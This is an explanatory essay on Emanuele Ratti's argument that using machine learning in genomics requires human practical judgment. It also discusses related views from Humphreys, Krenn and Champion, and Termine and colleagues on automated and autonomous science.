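# Emanuele Ratti on practical judgment and automated science: machine learning in biology

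## The question: could machine learning do science without scientists?

In automated science, machines take over work that scientists used to do, such as running experiments, analysing the results and, in the most ambitious versions, choosing what to investigate. Much of the present interest in it comes from machine learning (ML), a family of methods by which a computer finds patterns in example data and uses them to predict or sort new data. Biologists rely on ML heavily because they work with data too large to search by eye, such as the roughly three billion letters of the human genome. In *Phronesis and Automated Science*, a 2020 book chapter, the philosopher of science Emanuele Ratti argues that ML could not make biologists dispensable. Drawing on Aristotle, he argues that using ML well takes a kind of practical judgment that nobody can turn into rules.

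### The author and the book

Ratti is a Senior Lecturer in philosophy at Bristol. He earned his doctorate at the European School of Molecular Medicine in Milan, in a programme that placed philosophers in biomedical laboratories, according to the University of Bristol's *Dr Emanuele Ratti*, and he also interned for a year in a bioinformatics lab. He wrote the chapter at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, where he worked from 2016 to 2020 before moving to Linz and then Bristol. His first job at Notre Dame was on a project called Developing Virtues in the Practice of Science. The Social Trends Institute describes his task as listing the virtues and dispositions that historians and philosophers have valued in science, especially experimental biology. This work probably explains why he uses the language of virtue in a chapter about algorithms.

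The chapter began as a talk at the Campus Bio-Medico University of Rome, where philosophers and other scholars met on 5 and 6 March 2018 to discuss whether machines can substitute for scientists in the crucial parts of their work. According to the abstracts on the Social Trends Institute's *Will Science Remain Human?* page, Ratti claimed in Rome that ML generates no new knowledge. He held that it finds further instances of knowledge that people have already codified, and that its predictions surprise us only because we compute slowly. He also claimed that ML depends on human beings at every level of the analysis. In the chapter he argues only for the claim about dependence, so he can grant that ML might find something new and still deny that it could do so alone.

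Marta Bertolaso and Fabio Sterpetti, who took part in the meeting, edited the resulting book, *A Critical Reflection on Automated Science* (Springer, 2020). They included differing views. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher at the University of Virginia and the main defender of the idea that science need not centre on humans, wrote the opening chapter, which cautiously welcomed automated science. Ratti's chapter is in the second part, on computer modelling.

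### The claim he opposes

In the penultimate draft, Ratti describes his target as the view that AI "will take care of every aspect of scientific discovery" because it will soon surpass human cognitive abilities. He cites three works for this view, but their claims vary considerably in strength.

Ahmed Alkhateeb goes furthest in his 2017 Aeon essay *Science has outgrown the human mind and its limited capacities*, which Ratti cites under the title *The Atlantic* gave it. Alkhateeb begins by noting that more than 1.2 million biomedical papers are published in a year, of which the average scientist reads about 250. He then argues that discovery is algorithmic, meaning that researchers repeat a finite series of steps until they get a meaningful result. He credits this insight to Francis Bacon, the seventeenth-century philosopher who divided the scientific method into collecting observations, forming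 hypotheses and testing them. Alkhateeb reasons that a machine can in principle do anything algorithmic, but he concedes that nobody had yet worked out how to use machines in all three steps and make each step feed the next.

*Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) describes a program that searched for physical laws in measurements of simple laboratory systems, such as masses on springs and a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another). Schmidt and Lipson filmed these systems and extracted the positions and speeds. Their program built equations at random from elements such as plus signs, sines and constants, kept those that fitted best, recombined them and tried again. The hard part was excluding formulas that stay constant for trivial reasons, as sin²x + cos²x always equals 1. So the program scored each candidate on whether it correctly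 predicted how the measured quantities change relative to one another. With no physics built in, the program found the double pendulum's energy law after some 30 hours of computing.

Schmidt and Lipson still chose which variables to supply. Velocities led the search towards energy laws, and accelerations led it towards equations of motion. The search produced about ten equations for each system, and the researchers picked the final one by hand. They acknowledged that someone also had to justify and interpret the equations.

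Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues (2011) automated an even narrower task in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data*. Their system mined the text of published brain-imaging studies and pooled the findings into maps that link mental states to patterns of brain activity. It summarises a literature too large to read, but does not automate most of discovery.

Only Alkhateeb comes near the view that Ratti attacks, and he offers it as a possibility. Others do hold the view. The book's introduction, Bertolaso and Sterpetti's *Introduction. Human Perspectives on the Quest for Knowledge*, lists several authors who think humans are becoming increasingly dispensable in the pursuit of knowledge, and others who see automated discovery as the aim of AI. But the three works Ratti chose are weak evidence that many scientists expected to be replaced outright.

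### Two scenarios

"Automated science" can mean anything from using a pipetting robot to doing science without scientists, so Ratti borrows a distinction from Humphreys (2008). In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys called science that machines carry out at least in part, but that humans still have to deal with, the *hybrid scenario*. He called completely automated science the *automated scenario*. On his account, the models and outputs of a hybrid science must suit the people who will use them as well as the computer, so the limits of human understanding still matter, whereas they could be ignored in an automated science. Humphreys found the automated scenario more philosophically interesting, but he expected the hybrid scenario to last for the near term and confined his article to it.

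Spaceflight is a simple example of the hybrid scenario, because computers took over most of the calculations while people still decided where to fly. The first American space flights needed calculations by human mathematicians such as Katherine Johnson, but computers did most of that work by the time of the lunar missions, according to *More-than-human science*, an essay in *Aeon*. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) describes the hybrid arrangement as a kind of translation, in which scientists put the relevant parts of a machine's procedure and output into the terms of their own field and can then judge them by that field's standards.

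Ratti accepts the hybrid scenario, which he calls uncontroversial and expects to stay. He rejects the automated scenario, which he defines as computers replacing all human activity in science and human authority over what counts as knowledge. Such a strong definition leaves him less to prove. A laboratory where machines did nearly everything but one person decided whether the results were good enough would still be hybrid, so Ratti could be right about the automated scenario even if most working scientists lost their jobs.

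### What machine learning does

ML begins with a problem, which Ratti divides into four parts: the inputs, the outputs to be computed from them, a sample of input–output pairs already observed, and the range of real situations that the sample is supposed to resemble. For an online shop, the inputs might be facts about customers and the outputs the products they buy. The algorithm uses the sample to produce a *model*, a stored numerical relation between inputs and outputs. Given a new input, the model makes a prediction, typically the probability of a particular output.

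His biological example is the search for transcription start sites. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, which is called transcription, and the start site is the point on the DNA where the copying begins. *Machine learning in genetics and genomics* (Libbrecht and Noble 2015), the review that Ratti uses for most of his technical material, describes the work in three stages. First, a researcher devises an algorithm that seems likely to succeed. The algorithm then processes a large collection of DNA sequences, each with a *label* that marks it as a start site or not, and stores a model. Finally, the researcher uses the model to label new sequences. Researchers can check the result by holding back some labelled sequences from the training and comparing the model's labels with the known ones. Where no known labels exist, they have to test the predictions in the laboratory.

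A model of this sort can be very simple. Libbrecht and Noble give one for a neighbouring task, finding the places where a particular protein attaches to DNA. Take many known attachment sites, all *w* letters long, and line them up. At each position, count how often each of the four DNA letters (A, C, G, T) occurs. The result is a table *M* with four rows and *w* columns, and that table is the whole model. To score a new stretch of DNA, look up the frequency of each of its letters at its position, divide by how common that letter is in ordinary background DNA, *B*, and multiply the results:

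score = [M(letter 1, position 1) / B(letter 1)] × … × [M(letter w, position w) / B(letter w)]

Suppose A fills the seventh position in 80 per cent of the known sites but makes up only 25 per cent of the background. An A there then multiplies a new sequence's score by 3.2. A high final score suggests an attachment site. Anyone can see from such a table why one sequence outscored another. This is often impossible with deep learning, which stacks many layers of calculation, and Ratti notes that such models can produce results without anyone knowing how.

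In both examples the training data carry labels, so the learning is *supervised*. In *unsupervised* learning the data have no labels. The algorithm receives the raw data and the number of groups wanted, and puts similar items together. Biologists have used it to divide the genome into segments according to chemical measurements taken along the DNA. The algorithm only numbers the groups, so a person has to work out what each one is biologically. But unsupervised learning can find a kind of genomic element that nobody had thought to label, whereas a supervised method, as Libbrecht and Noble point out, can only find more examples of the kinds in its training data.

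Problems also differ in the output they require. In *classification* the output is a category, such as "start site" or "not a start site". In *regression* it is a number on a continuous scale. Ratti illustrates the difference with nucleosomes, the protein spools around which DNA winds. For the same DNA sequence, a researcher can ask how heavily nucleosomes cover each position, which is regression, or which regions are free of them, which is classification. The researcher's interests determine which question to ask. This is one of six decisions in ML work on which Ratti builds his case against automation.

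In all these methods, the regularity that an algorithm extracts is, in Ratti's words, "numerical and devoid of content", and it holds only for situations like those in the sample. A model that recognises start sites in human DNA may fail on another species, or on promoters, the nearby stretches of DNA that help to switch transcription on. Somebody has to notice when a new case is too different from the sample.

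### Making and acting

Ratti explains what that person contributes by drawing on the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of practical activity, each with its own form of excellence.

*Poiesis* is making, which aims at a product separate from the activity itself. A carpenter who builds a chair, for example, has done well if the chair is sound. The knowledge that perfects making is *techne*, which Ratti understands as knowledge of the rules and standards for making a good product.

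*Praxis* is action whose aim is to act well rather than to make a separate product. Breaking bad news to a friend is an example. General advice may help, but it cannot settle whether this friend needs to hear everything at once this evening or would be better left alone until morning. The excellence that perfects praxis is *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. A person who has it recognises which features of a situation matter and finds the right mean between extremes, such as bluntness and evasion. People acquire it by living and acting with others, and it expresses their character.

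Ratti says he takes this reading of Aristotle mostly from the philosopher Joseph Dunne's *Back to the Rough Ground* (1997). In the passage Ratti quotes, Dunne describes the possessor of techne as someone "who understands the principles underlying the production" of a thing, which sounds like more than having a set of rules. A good carpenter adjusts to the grain of a particular plank, and this skill may be part of techne. Ratti needs the narrower sense of techne as rule-following, because following rules is what he takes computers to do. In a broader sense of techne, some of the judgment he assigns to phronesis might already belong to skilled making. He leaves open whether Aristotle thought making could be separated from phronesis, and he claims for ML only "something analogous to phronesis", because training a model is not part of ethics.

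Ratti argues that machine learning (ML) depends on humans and cannot be the basis of an automated science, so long as "science" means the activity humans carry out. He holds that computer scientists see their work as poiesis (making) perfected by techne (technical skill), but that ML in biology also requires something like phronesis (practical wisdom), which nobody can reduce to rules. Even if someone found such rules, he adds, human judgment would still depend on a biological constitution that computers lack.

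## Ratti's argument that judgment cannot be automated

Ratti lists six decisions that come up in the everyday work of applying machine learning to genomes. He argues that each needs a person, because the technical rules allow several options and the right one depends on the case. Libbrecht and Noble, whose examples he uses, wrote their review as practical guidance for geneticists and took no position on whether machines could replace them.

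### The decisions

A researcher choosing an algorithm has to decide whether to use supervised or unsupervised learning. Supervised learning requires labelled data, and even when these are available it may be a mistake, because it assumes that the training data and the data to be analysed have the same statistical properties. Libbrecht and Noble give the example of a gene finder, a program that locates genes in DNA. If researchers train it on human genes, it will probably do badly on the mouse genome. Ratti adds that it might still do well enough for some purposes. Someone therefore has to notice the mismatch, work out what it means biologically and decide how much error is acceptable. Ratti thinks that nobody can automate this decision, because there is no sharp line between reliable and unreliable results. Whether a result counts as reliable depends partly on what the scientists expect and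 how well they can interpret the output.

Some mismatches are harder to spot. One laboratory method for mapping transcription start sites misses every gene whose RNA lacks the usual chemical tail. Libbrecht and Noble warn that a model trained on the results will be biased if those genes also look different around their start sites. A researcher would have to know the method to suspect this.

The next decision is how to build existing biological knowledge into the problem, which Ratti calls encoding prior knowledge. His example is the choice between regression and classification in the study of nucleosomes. Researchers could use regression, since the laboratory data are counts of how many nucleosome-sized fragments cover each DNA letter, but biologists may care mainly about the stretches that have no nucleosomes. Libbrecht and Noble note that switching to classification makes the problem easier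 and builds in the belief that these stretches are especially interesting. For Ratti, the choice depends on the task and on the researcher's background knowledge and experience. The mathematical result that no learning algorithm works best on every problem gives him some support, because it means researchers have to match the method to what they already know.

Researchers also select the *features*, the measurements that the algorithm receives. Ratti gives no biological example, but Libbrecht and Noble describe a study that averaged its measurements over windows of 100 DNA letters. Averaging probably suited the measurements of chemical marks on nucleosomes, because a nucleosome covers 147 letters and finer detail may mean little. But it may have erased useful information from the measurements of how accessible the DNA is.

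Many supervised methods discard unhelpful features automatically, but the researcher still has to decide what the selection is for. A cheap clinical test needs as few genes as possible, while a study of how a disease arises needs all the relevant genes and no others. Another researcher may only want the most accurate predictions. Libbrecht and Noble report that researchers are often disappointed to find that no selection is best for more than one of these purposes.

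Ratti includes missing data under the same heading. A value may be missing because a device was defective, which is irrelevant to the biology, or because a signal was so strong that it saturated the detector, which is informative. The two cases call for different treatment, and Ratti later uses this choice as "a good case in point" for phronesis. It is one of his weaker examples, because Libbrecht and Noble describe a method that fills each gap with a zero and adds a yes-or-no feature recording whether the value was present. A sufficiently sophisticated model can then learn whether the absence matters, so nobody has to decide in advance.

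Data curation comes earlier, when someone organises and labels the data for a public database. Ratti relies on the philosopher Sabina Leonelli (2016), who describes how curators capture "embodied knowledge", the know-how people gain by doing experiments. In *Data-Centric Biology*, a review of Leonelli's book of the same name, Adrian Currie explains that curators have two tasks. They remove local peculiarities so that other laboratories can combine the data with their own, and they record how the data arose so that later users can judge what the data are evidence for.

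Suppose a curator is labelling measurements of plant growth. A geneticist comparing plants from one greenhouse may not need to know how much light they had, but someone pooling results from ten greenhouses will. Ratti argues that choosing labels depends on guesses about future users. These guesses vary even within a close-knit field, he adds, and making them takes expertise in biology as well as computing. Currie draws a similar lesson from Leonelli, that there is "no algorithm for scientific integration".

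A computer scientist and a biologist usually have to work together to interpret the numbered groups that unsupervised learning produces. In a short essay for the collection *Virtue and the Practice of Science*, Ratti describes their negotiation as opaque and hard to reduce to rules. They may also find more than one sound answer, since researchers with different aims can interpret the same groups differently, and Ratti welcomes this variety. In the chapter he adds that "no computer can possibly achieve" the integration of fields that such collaboration requires, but he gives no separate argument for this.

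### Evaluating a model: the enhancer example

The remaining decision is how to judge a model's performance. Ratti's example is the search for enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the transcription of a gene. Enhancers are rare, so simple accuracy is misleading. In a simulation by Libbrecht and Noble, a model classified 99.9 per cent of DNA segments correctly but found only 0.5 per cent of the enhancers. Labelling every segment a non-enhancer would have been almost as accurate.

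Researchers therefore use two other measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of real enhancers that the model finds, and *precision* is the share of its predictions that are right. Improving one tends to worsen the other. When Libbrecht and Noble retrained their model on a better balance of examples, it reached 81 per cent sensitivity but only 40 per cent precision. They then gave the negative examples more weight, and got 53 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent precision. They preferred the second version because the first was no use for finding enhancers that experiments could confirm. A researcher who wanted a first list with few omissions might have preferred the first version.

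A hypothetical example shows where judgment is involved. Suppose a genome contains 1,000 real enhancers and a laboratory can choose between two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 1,200 | 500 |
| Correct predictions | 800 | 450 |
| False alarms | 400 | 50 |
| Enhancers missed | 200 | 550 |
| Sensitivity | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | 450 / 1,000 = 45% |
| Precision | 800 / 1,200 = 67% | 450 / 500 = 90% |

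Let *m* be the cost of missing an enhancer and *f* the cost of a false alarm. The total costs are:

cost of A = 200*m* + 400*f*

cost of B = 550*m* + 50*f*

cost of B − cost of A = 350(*m* − *f*)

If a miss and a false alarm each count as 1 unit, the models tie at 600 units. A does better whenever misses count more than false alarms. For example, if a miss counts as 3 units and a false alarm as 1, A totals 1,000 and B totals 1,700. B does better when false alarms count more. If a false alarm counts as 3 units and a miss as 1, A totals 1,400 and B totals 700.

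A laboratory that can run only a few follow-up experiments should probably choose B to avoid false alarms. A team looking for any enhancer that might explain a child's inherited disease should probably choose A, because misses matter more to it. A computer can do the sum by following a rule, and it could compare thousands of models in the same way. But the ratio of *m* to *f* depends on the aim of the research and cannot be calculated from the counts in the table.

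Libbrecht and Noble offer a partial rule here too. They suggest measuring precision among a fixed number of predictions if researchers plan a fixed number of follow-up tests, and sensitivity at a set level of precision, such as 95 per cent, if researchers will publish the positive predictions. So once somebody has stated the aim, choosing the measure can be fairly mechanical. The example supports Ratti's argument most strongly for the choice of aim.

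### The parallel with laboratory work

Ratti uses experimental biology to explain what kind of ability these decisions require. He says that molecular biologists rarely run one decisive test of a theory. They start with a general hypothesis about how something in the cell affects a process, derive predictions from it and run experiments, and the results suggest further experiments. They have to adapt standard techniques to the system they are studying, and they learn to "feel" how it responds.

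Shannon Vallor (2014), in *Experimental Virtue*, calls the relevant excellence *perceptual responsiveness*. It is the habit of noticing the lines of investigation a phenomenon opens up and pursuing those likely to reveal the most. Vallor counts it as a virtue because people acquire it through practice and admire those who have it, and because no set of rules produces it.

Ratti interprets these invitations as *affordances*, a term from psychology for properties of an object that suggest how to use it, as a handle suggests pulling. An affordance exists whether or not anyone notices it, but only someone with the right experience can use it. Ratti thinks Vallor gives too little weight to the researcher's experience. If he is right, two good biologists could take the same experiment in different directions.

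Ratti claims that people who use ML in biology need a similar virtue, though not necessarily the same one. He also borrows some of the smaller virtues that the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas thought practical wisdom required. An ML practitioner needs caution about certain values in the results, and a curator needs foresight about who will use a database. Both need docility, in the old sense of being willing to learn from others, such as a biologist who disagrees about what a group of DNA segments represents. Ratti sums up the division of labour as "Computers suggest, humans decide".

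### Why the rules run out

Ratti doubts that anyone could write down how good researchers make these decisions. One of his reasons comes from Joseph Dunne, whose reading of Aristotle he relies on. Dunne argues that the considerations behind an action are too varied to measure on a single scale, so different people in the same situation will give them different weight. He connects this with the claim by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn that no algorithm can choose between scientific theories.

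Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five standard marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in producing new findings. Scientists share these criteria but can disagree about how to apply them, and the criteria often conflict. Even accuracy alone may not settle a dispute. The oxygen theory of burning accounted better for the weights of substances in reactions, but the older phlogiston theory explained why metals are more alike than their ores, so chemists had to decide which success mattered more.

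But Kuhn's claim is narrower than Ratti needs. As Samir Okasha (2011) points out in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Kuhn meant that there is no *unique* algorithm. Many algorithms would be acceptable, each weighting the criteria differently, and there is no neutral way to choose among them. The enhancer example is similar, because every ratio of *m* to *f* gives a good rule for choosing a model. Kuhn therefore helps Ratti show that competent scientists can reasonably differ, but not that a computer couldn't make the choice, since a programmer could give it one of the acceptable weightings.

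Ratti then explains why anyone expects full automation. He argues that computer scientists think of science as a kind of making governed by techne alone. On this view, research produces something separate from the researcher, such as a model, which others can evaluate without knowing who made it. If good making only requires following rules, a machine that had the rules could do it.

Ratti compares his criticism with Thomas Stapleford's in *Making and the Virtues*. Stapleford divides making into fabrication and design. In fabrication, some people can set the goal and others can carry out the work, as when a builder follows a finished plan. In design, the maker has to keep judging what is worth achieving. Stapleford classes scientific research as design and argues that it involves ethical and political judgments. Ratti applies a similar idea to building models. An ML practitioner aims at an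 adequate model, but has to judge what would be adequate for the particular biological question and data.

The diagnosis is plausible for someone who thinks discovery is an algorithm. But Ratti gives little evidence that computer scientists in general think this way, and his main technical source suggests otherwise. Libbrecht and Noble write that the "art" of practical machine learning lies largely in understanding the details of a particular problem, and they expect demand for human experts to grow.

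Ratti's last reason draws on psychology. He identifies phronesis with trained intuition, as Robin Hogarth describes it in *Educating Intuition* (2001). Hogarth distinguishes a deliberate system, which handles tasks that need conscious attention, from a tacit system, which needs little or none. With experience in a field, people store ways of interpreting situations in the tacit system. When a similar case comes up, they have a feeling of knowing what to do but cannot explain how they reached it. They can reconstruct their reasons afterwards, though often in several different ways.

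Ratti concludes that we cannot turn phronesis into rules, "or at least now". His abstract states, less cautiously, that such rules would contradict the definition of phronesis. He also notes the irony that deep learning models are opaque too. The comparison is awkward for him, because engineers built those models without being able to state the rules they work by.

### The objection from future transparency

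Ratti considers the objection that psychologists might one day work out how intuition operates, and that a computer scientist could then write the process into a program. This would be worth trying, since expert intuitions can be very good. Ratti grants that "in principle, this sounds right".

He replies that intuitions also depend on human biology. According to Hogarth, a human being consists of many information-processing systems, and Ratti takes our intuitions to be the product of all these systems working together. Nobody knows how the systems combine, but Ratti holds that our intuitions are deeply rooted in the kind of body we have. Computers have no such body, so we should not expect them to have the same intuitions. He writes that trying to automate science by comparing what humans and computers can do is like trying to teach a dog to be a cat.

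This reply gives a reason to expect a computer's intuitions to differ from ours, but not to expect them to be worse, so a computer may still succeed at the same task. Ratti would probably accept this, because his claim is about science as a human activity and he does not argue that computers must get poorer results.

His closing argument has three premises:

1. Any scientific activity depends on phronesis.
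2. Phronesis is the way it is because of the way humans are.
3. Computers are not like us.

Conclusion: attempts to automate scientific practice completely are "hard to understand".

The first premise covers all of science, although Ratti has argued for it only from molecular biology and its use of ML. The conclusion is also milder than some of his other statements. A few paragraphs earlier, he writes that AI replacing humans in all their scientific activities "cannot possibly happen". Here he instead suggests that the idea of complete automation is confused, as he does in the abstract when he calls the question "ill-posed".

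Ratti acknowledges that the argument applies only to "anthropocentric" science, the kind that humans practise. It does not rule out a science tailored to AI, which Humphreys suggested in 2004 when he wrote of "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities". Ratti admits that he does not fully understand this suggestion. He finds it strange to call such a practice science, because the only science we know is human.

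## Other views, and how Ratti's own has changed

### Humphreys and the place of humans

Humphreys thought that philosophers of science had centred their subject on human beings for no good reason. They treated the limits of what people can observe and understand as the limits of scientific knowledge. Telescopes and other instruments had already taken over part of the observing. In a passage that Ratti quotes, Humphreys wrote that the methods of computational science go further and "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise", because computers can represent and calculate things that no person could.

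By 2009 he regarded some fields as already automated, including much of genomic analysis. This is awkward for Ratti, who draws his six decisions from genomics. The two philosophers may have had different parts of the work in mind. Once set up, a gene finder can process thousands of genomes unattended, but most of Ratti's decisions come before it runs or after it finishes.

Humphreys's main worry was opacity. He called a process essentially opaque to someone if that person, given the kind of being they are, cannot know everything that matters for judging it. Deep neural networks add what he called *representational opacity*. Each number in Libbrecht and Noble's table of DNA letters stands for one letter at one position, but a neural network spreads a single feature over many units, and each unit helps to represent many features. Engineers choose the overall design, but the representations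 form during training. Humphreys thought that some of them might correspond to aspects of reality "to which humans are not accustomed, and perhaps not even able to interpret".

This probably explains the title of Humphreys's chapter in the 2020 book, *Why Automated Science Should Be Cautiously Welcomed*. If human concepts capture only part of nature, a machine that doesn't rely on them might find things people would miss. But if nobody can interpret its representations, it is hard to tell whether they capture something real or merely fit the data. Bertolaso and Sterpetti call the chapter moderately optimistic. They add that Humphreys compared the problem with the dispute over scientific realism, which is about whether a theory's success is evidence that the unobservable things in it exist.

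In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval (2026) doubts that generic networks represent anything in the scientific sense. On some accounts, a model represents part of the world only because scientists interpret it that way, and people who apply a generic network with little theory skip this interpretation.

### A programme for building artificial scientists

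Humphreys described automated science but did not explain how to build it. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, propose a way to start. Mario Krenn leads a laboratory in Tübingen that uses AI to design physics experiments, and Heather Champion is a philosopher. They want researchers to study the traits that make human scientists successful, define each trait without assuming that the scientist is human, and turn the definition into a quantity that a computer can maximise.

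Programmers have already done something like this for curiosity. They reward a program for taking actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, and programs trained in this way have learned to play many video games without using the score. For surprise, there is a formula that measures how far an observation changes one's beliefs:

surprise = sum over all hypotheses *h* of P(*h* after) × log₂ [P(*h* after) / P(*h* before)]

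If a biologist thinks it equally likely that a gene does or does not affect growth, and an experiment makes her 90 per cent sure that it does, the surprise is 0.53 bits. Any particular pattern of static on a screen is far less probable than her result, but its surprise is zero because it changes none of her beliefs. Krenn and Champion accept that the formula leaves something out, since scientists often describe surprise as partly a feeling of beauty.

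Their best example is Theseus, a program from Krenn's research in quantum optics. His earlier programs had designed experiments that no physicist had found, but it usually took weeks to work out why the designs succeeded. Around 2019 he and his colleagues wanted AI that would give them more understanding, and realised that they could not say what understanding was. They found an answer in an account that the philosopher Henk de Regt had developed with Dennis Dieks. On this account, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation.

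So the group wrote Theseus to produce designs that people could use in new situations. It represents an experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and simplifies the graph until physicists can usually understand it at once. In one case Theseus found a way to entangle qubits, the simplest quantum systems. The physicists saw which structure made the design work and extended it to more complex systems.

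Theseus is good evidence that a philosophical definition can improve an algorithm, but the understanding it produced was the physicists' own. Krenn and Champion have no computable measure of a machine's understanding. The condition "without performing exact calculations" is hard to apply to a computer, so they suggest asking whether a machine can teach what it has found. They concede that this test cannot be used on a large scale. People also cannot always learn from a machine's results. Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design more than a dozen gravitational wave detectors that are all, in theory, more sensitive than existing designs. After half a year of analysis, they could confirm the calculations but could not understand why the designs worked.

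Some of the traits on Krenn and Champion's list, such as curiosity and wonder, are emotions, which so far only living things have. Krenn and Champion leave open whether a computer could reproduce what these emotions do for a scientist, or whether that requires some kind of biological body. Ratti's argument from human biology depends on the answer, because if only the function matters, a computer might do what phronesis does without being like us.

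Krenn and Champion also expect people to remain the "strategic leaders" of autonomous science, setting its broad directions and allocating its resources. By Ratti's strict definition, that would still be hybrid science.

Duede and Friedman argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that a discoverer does not need human-like cognitive capacities. In their view, to discover something is to reveal or close a gap in knowledge, so an AI system can make discoveries without being a scientist. They point out that Jocelyn Bell Burnell discovered pulsars as a second-year doctoral student by following up an odd signal she could not explain.

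### Ratti's nearest allies

Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?* that displacement comes in degrees. In one of their examples, neuroscientists use features they choose themselves, such as brightness and colour, to predict how a person's brain will respond to an image. Their predictions are more accurate if they instead run the image through a neural network and use the network's internal activity. Styger and colleagues accept that this partly displaces scientists from choosing features. But people still choose the images, the recording set-up, the network and its training data, and they have acquired new tasks, such as checking models for bias.

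Styger and colleagues also claim that scientists cannot hand over the creation, testing and interpretation of ML outputs to ML itself. They support this mostly by describing current practice, which cannot prove that nobody will ever do so. They are more convincing when they argue that how much to delegate is a design choice. But they acknowledge that few researchers can afford to train the largest models, so most have to accept others' design decisions.

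Hansen and Quinon (2023) argue in *The importance of expert knowledge in big data and machine learning* that background theory is involved whenever people generate data, formulate a problem or evaluate an algorithm. They extend this to engineering, and hold that even designing a model's architecture requires knowledge of the field. Ratti now disputes the claim about architecture.

### Building a model without biology

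In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini separate building an ML model from using it. They argue that people can build and train an accurate model without *domain theory* (the field's models, assumptions and vocabulary). They call this work *theory-indifferent*, meaning that domain theory may inform it but is not necessary. They accept that using a model in science does require domain theory.

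They contrast ML with the SIR model of epidemics, which divides a population into people who can catch a disease (*S*), people who have it and can pass it on (*I*), and people who have recovered or died (*R*). If the letters stand for shares of the population, the model is:

d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − γ*I*

d*R*/d*t* = γ*I*

Here β is the rate of infection and γ is the rate at which people stop being infectious. Every term represents a claim about how disease spreads, so modelers need knowledge of epidemics to write the equations. They use data only to estimate β and γ.

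To train an ML model, a computer adjusts a large set of numbers called weights, *w*, to reduce the model's error on the training examples. A common version is:

error(*w*) = average of (correct output − model's output)²

new *w* = old *w* − step size × slope of the error at *w*

Neither line mentions cells or genes, and the same procedure can fit a model of cancer risk or of someone's income.

Engineers also must choose *hyperparameters*, the settings that determine which models the training can produce. Termine and colleagues argue that the task and the format of the data are enough to guide this choice. Engineers use one type of network for images, whether they show cats or skin lesions, and another for sequences, whether they record brain signals or energy prices. Engineers also increasingly let another program choose the hyperparameters. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting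 protein structures, is an acknowledged exception, because its designers used knowledge of how proteins fold to plan the network.

Features have changed in a similar way. In older ML research on psychiatric disorders, people chose measurements from brain scans, such as the thickness of the cortex, because they knew these mattered for particular disorders. Convolutional networks, which are newer, pass small numerical filters over the scan and learn their own features from the pixels.

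Termine and colleagues infer that an ML design can move from one science to another unchanged. They imagine a network trained to spot signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. An engineer who knew nothing about knees could retrain it on knee scans of a similar format to detect arthritis. By contrast, researchers who borrowed the SIR model to study financial risk had to assume that risk spreads the way a disease does, and judging that assumption takes expertise in finance.

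The argument undercuts Ratti's case about two of his six decisions, encoding prior knowledge and selecting features. Biological knowledge can help with both, but an accurate model may not need it. The argument also weakens his case about choosing a learning method, since the task and the type of data may largely determine that choice. It doesn't affect his case about interpreting groups found by unsupervised learning, because interpreting results is part of using a model. The same is probably true of deciding which errors matter most when evaluating a model.

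Curation is a less clear case. Termine and colleagues accept that curators put biological theory into their datasets and that models inherit it, which they call *theory-infection*. But they do not count curation as part of building a model, since other specialists usually do it beforehand. Their conclusion therefore depends partly on what they count as building a model.

It also depends on what Termine and colleagues mean by accuracy, which is accuracy in predictions about new data with the same statistical distribution as the training data. The human gene finder applied to mouse DNA does not meet that condition. They mention researchers who think domain theory would make models more reliable in such cases, and leave open whether scientists *ought* to use it.

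Building a model without biological knowledge may still take judgment. Choosing hyperparameters by hand depends on mathematical and engineering considerations, and an experienced engineer's sense of what will work could be a kind of phronesis. So the joint paper does not refute Ratti's claim that ML needs practical judgment, but it removes his reason for thinking that model builders must also understand biology.

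### From automation to control

In his 2026 chapter on epistemic control, Ratti asks how far scientists remain in charge of the ML they use. He adapts an idea from the ethics of autonomous weapons, where it is not enough to have a person "in the loop" if that person can neither influence nor understand the weapon. In science, he proposes two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the tool conforms to the standards of the field, and scientists can establish that it does.
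- **Tracing:** at least one scientist can follow how the tool reached its result, in terms that the field accepts.

His example is the polymerase chain reaction, a standard way of copying DNA. Biologists can check each step against current benchmarks, which is tracking, and can explain how the steps led to the final result, which is tracing. The more fully a tool meets these two conditions, the more control its users have. Tracking fails if, for example, a network sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer using irrelevant information that somebody left in them. Krenn's detectors suggest that a tool can meet one condition better than the other, since physicists can verify the designs but cannot explain why they work.

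Ratti uses these conditions to answer Humphreys, whose view he calls pessimistic. The label fits Humphreys's doubts about human control better than it fits his attitude to automated science, which he was willing to welcome.

Ratti argues, first, that opacity matters only for some aims. Cancer researchers often want to explain a tumour by identifying the molecules and processes involved and showing how they work together. ML models tend to perform better with more features, but larger models are harder to turn into a mechanism that anyone can grasp. Ratti, who made this case with Ezequiel López-Rubio in 2021, calls the task impossible. But researchers also want to sort tumours into molecular types, and for that they can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how its parts relate to biology. So tracking fails when the aim is to explain tumours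 but succeeds when the aim is to classify them. Ratti says that a similar argument applies to opacity in how a network builds its representations, but he does not give that argument, so his answer covers only tracking.

He also argues that opacity affects only part of an ML system. People still define the problem, prepare the data and decide what good performance means. One of his examples is the F-score, which combines precision (*P*) and sensitivity (*R*) in a single number:

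F = (1 + *b*²)*PR* / (*b*²*P* + *R*)

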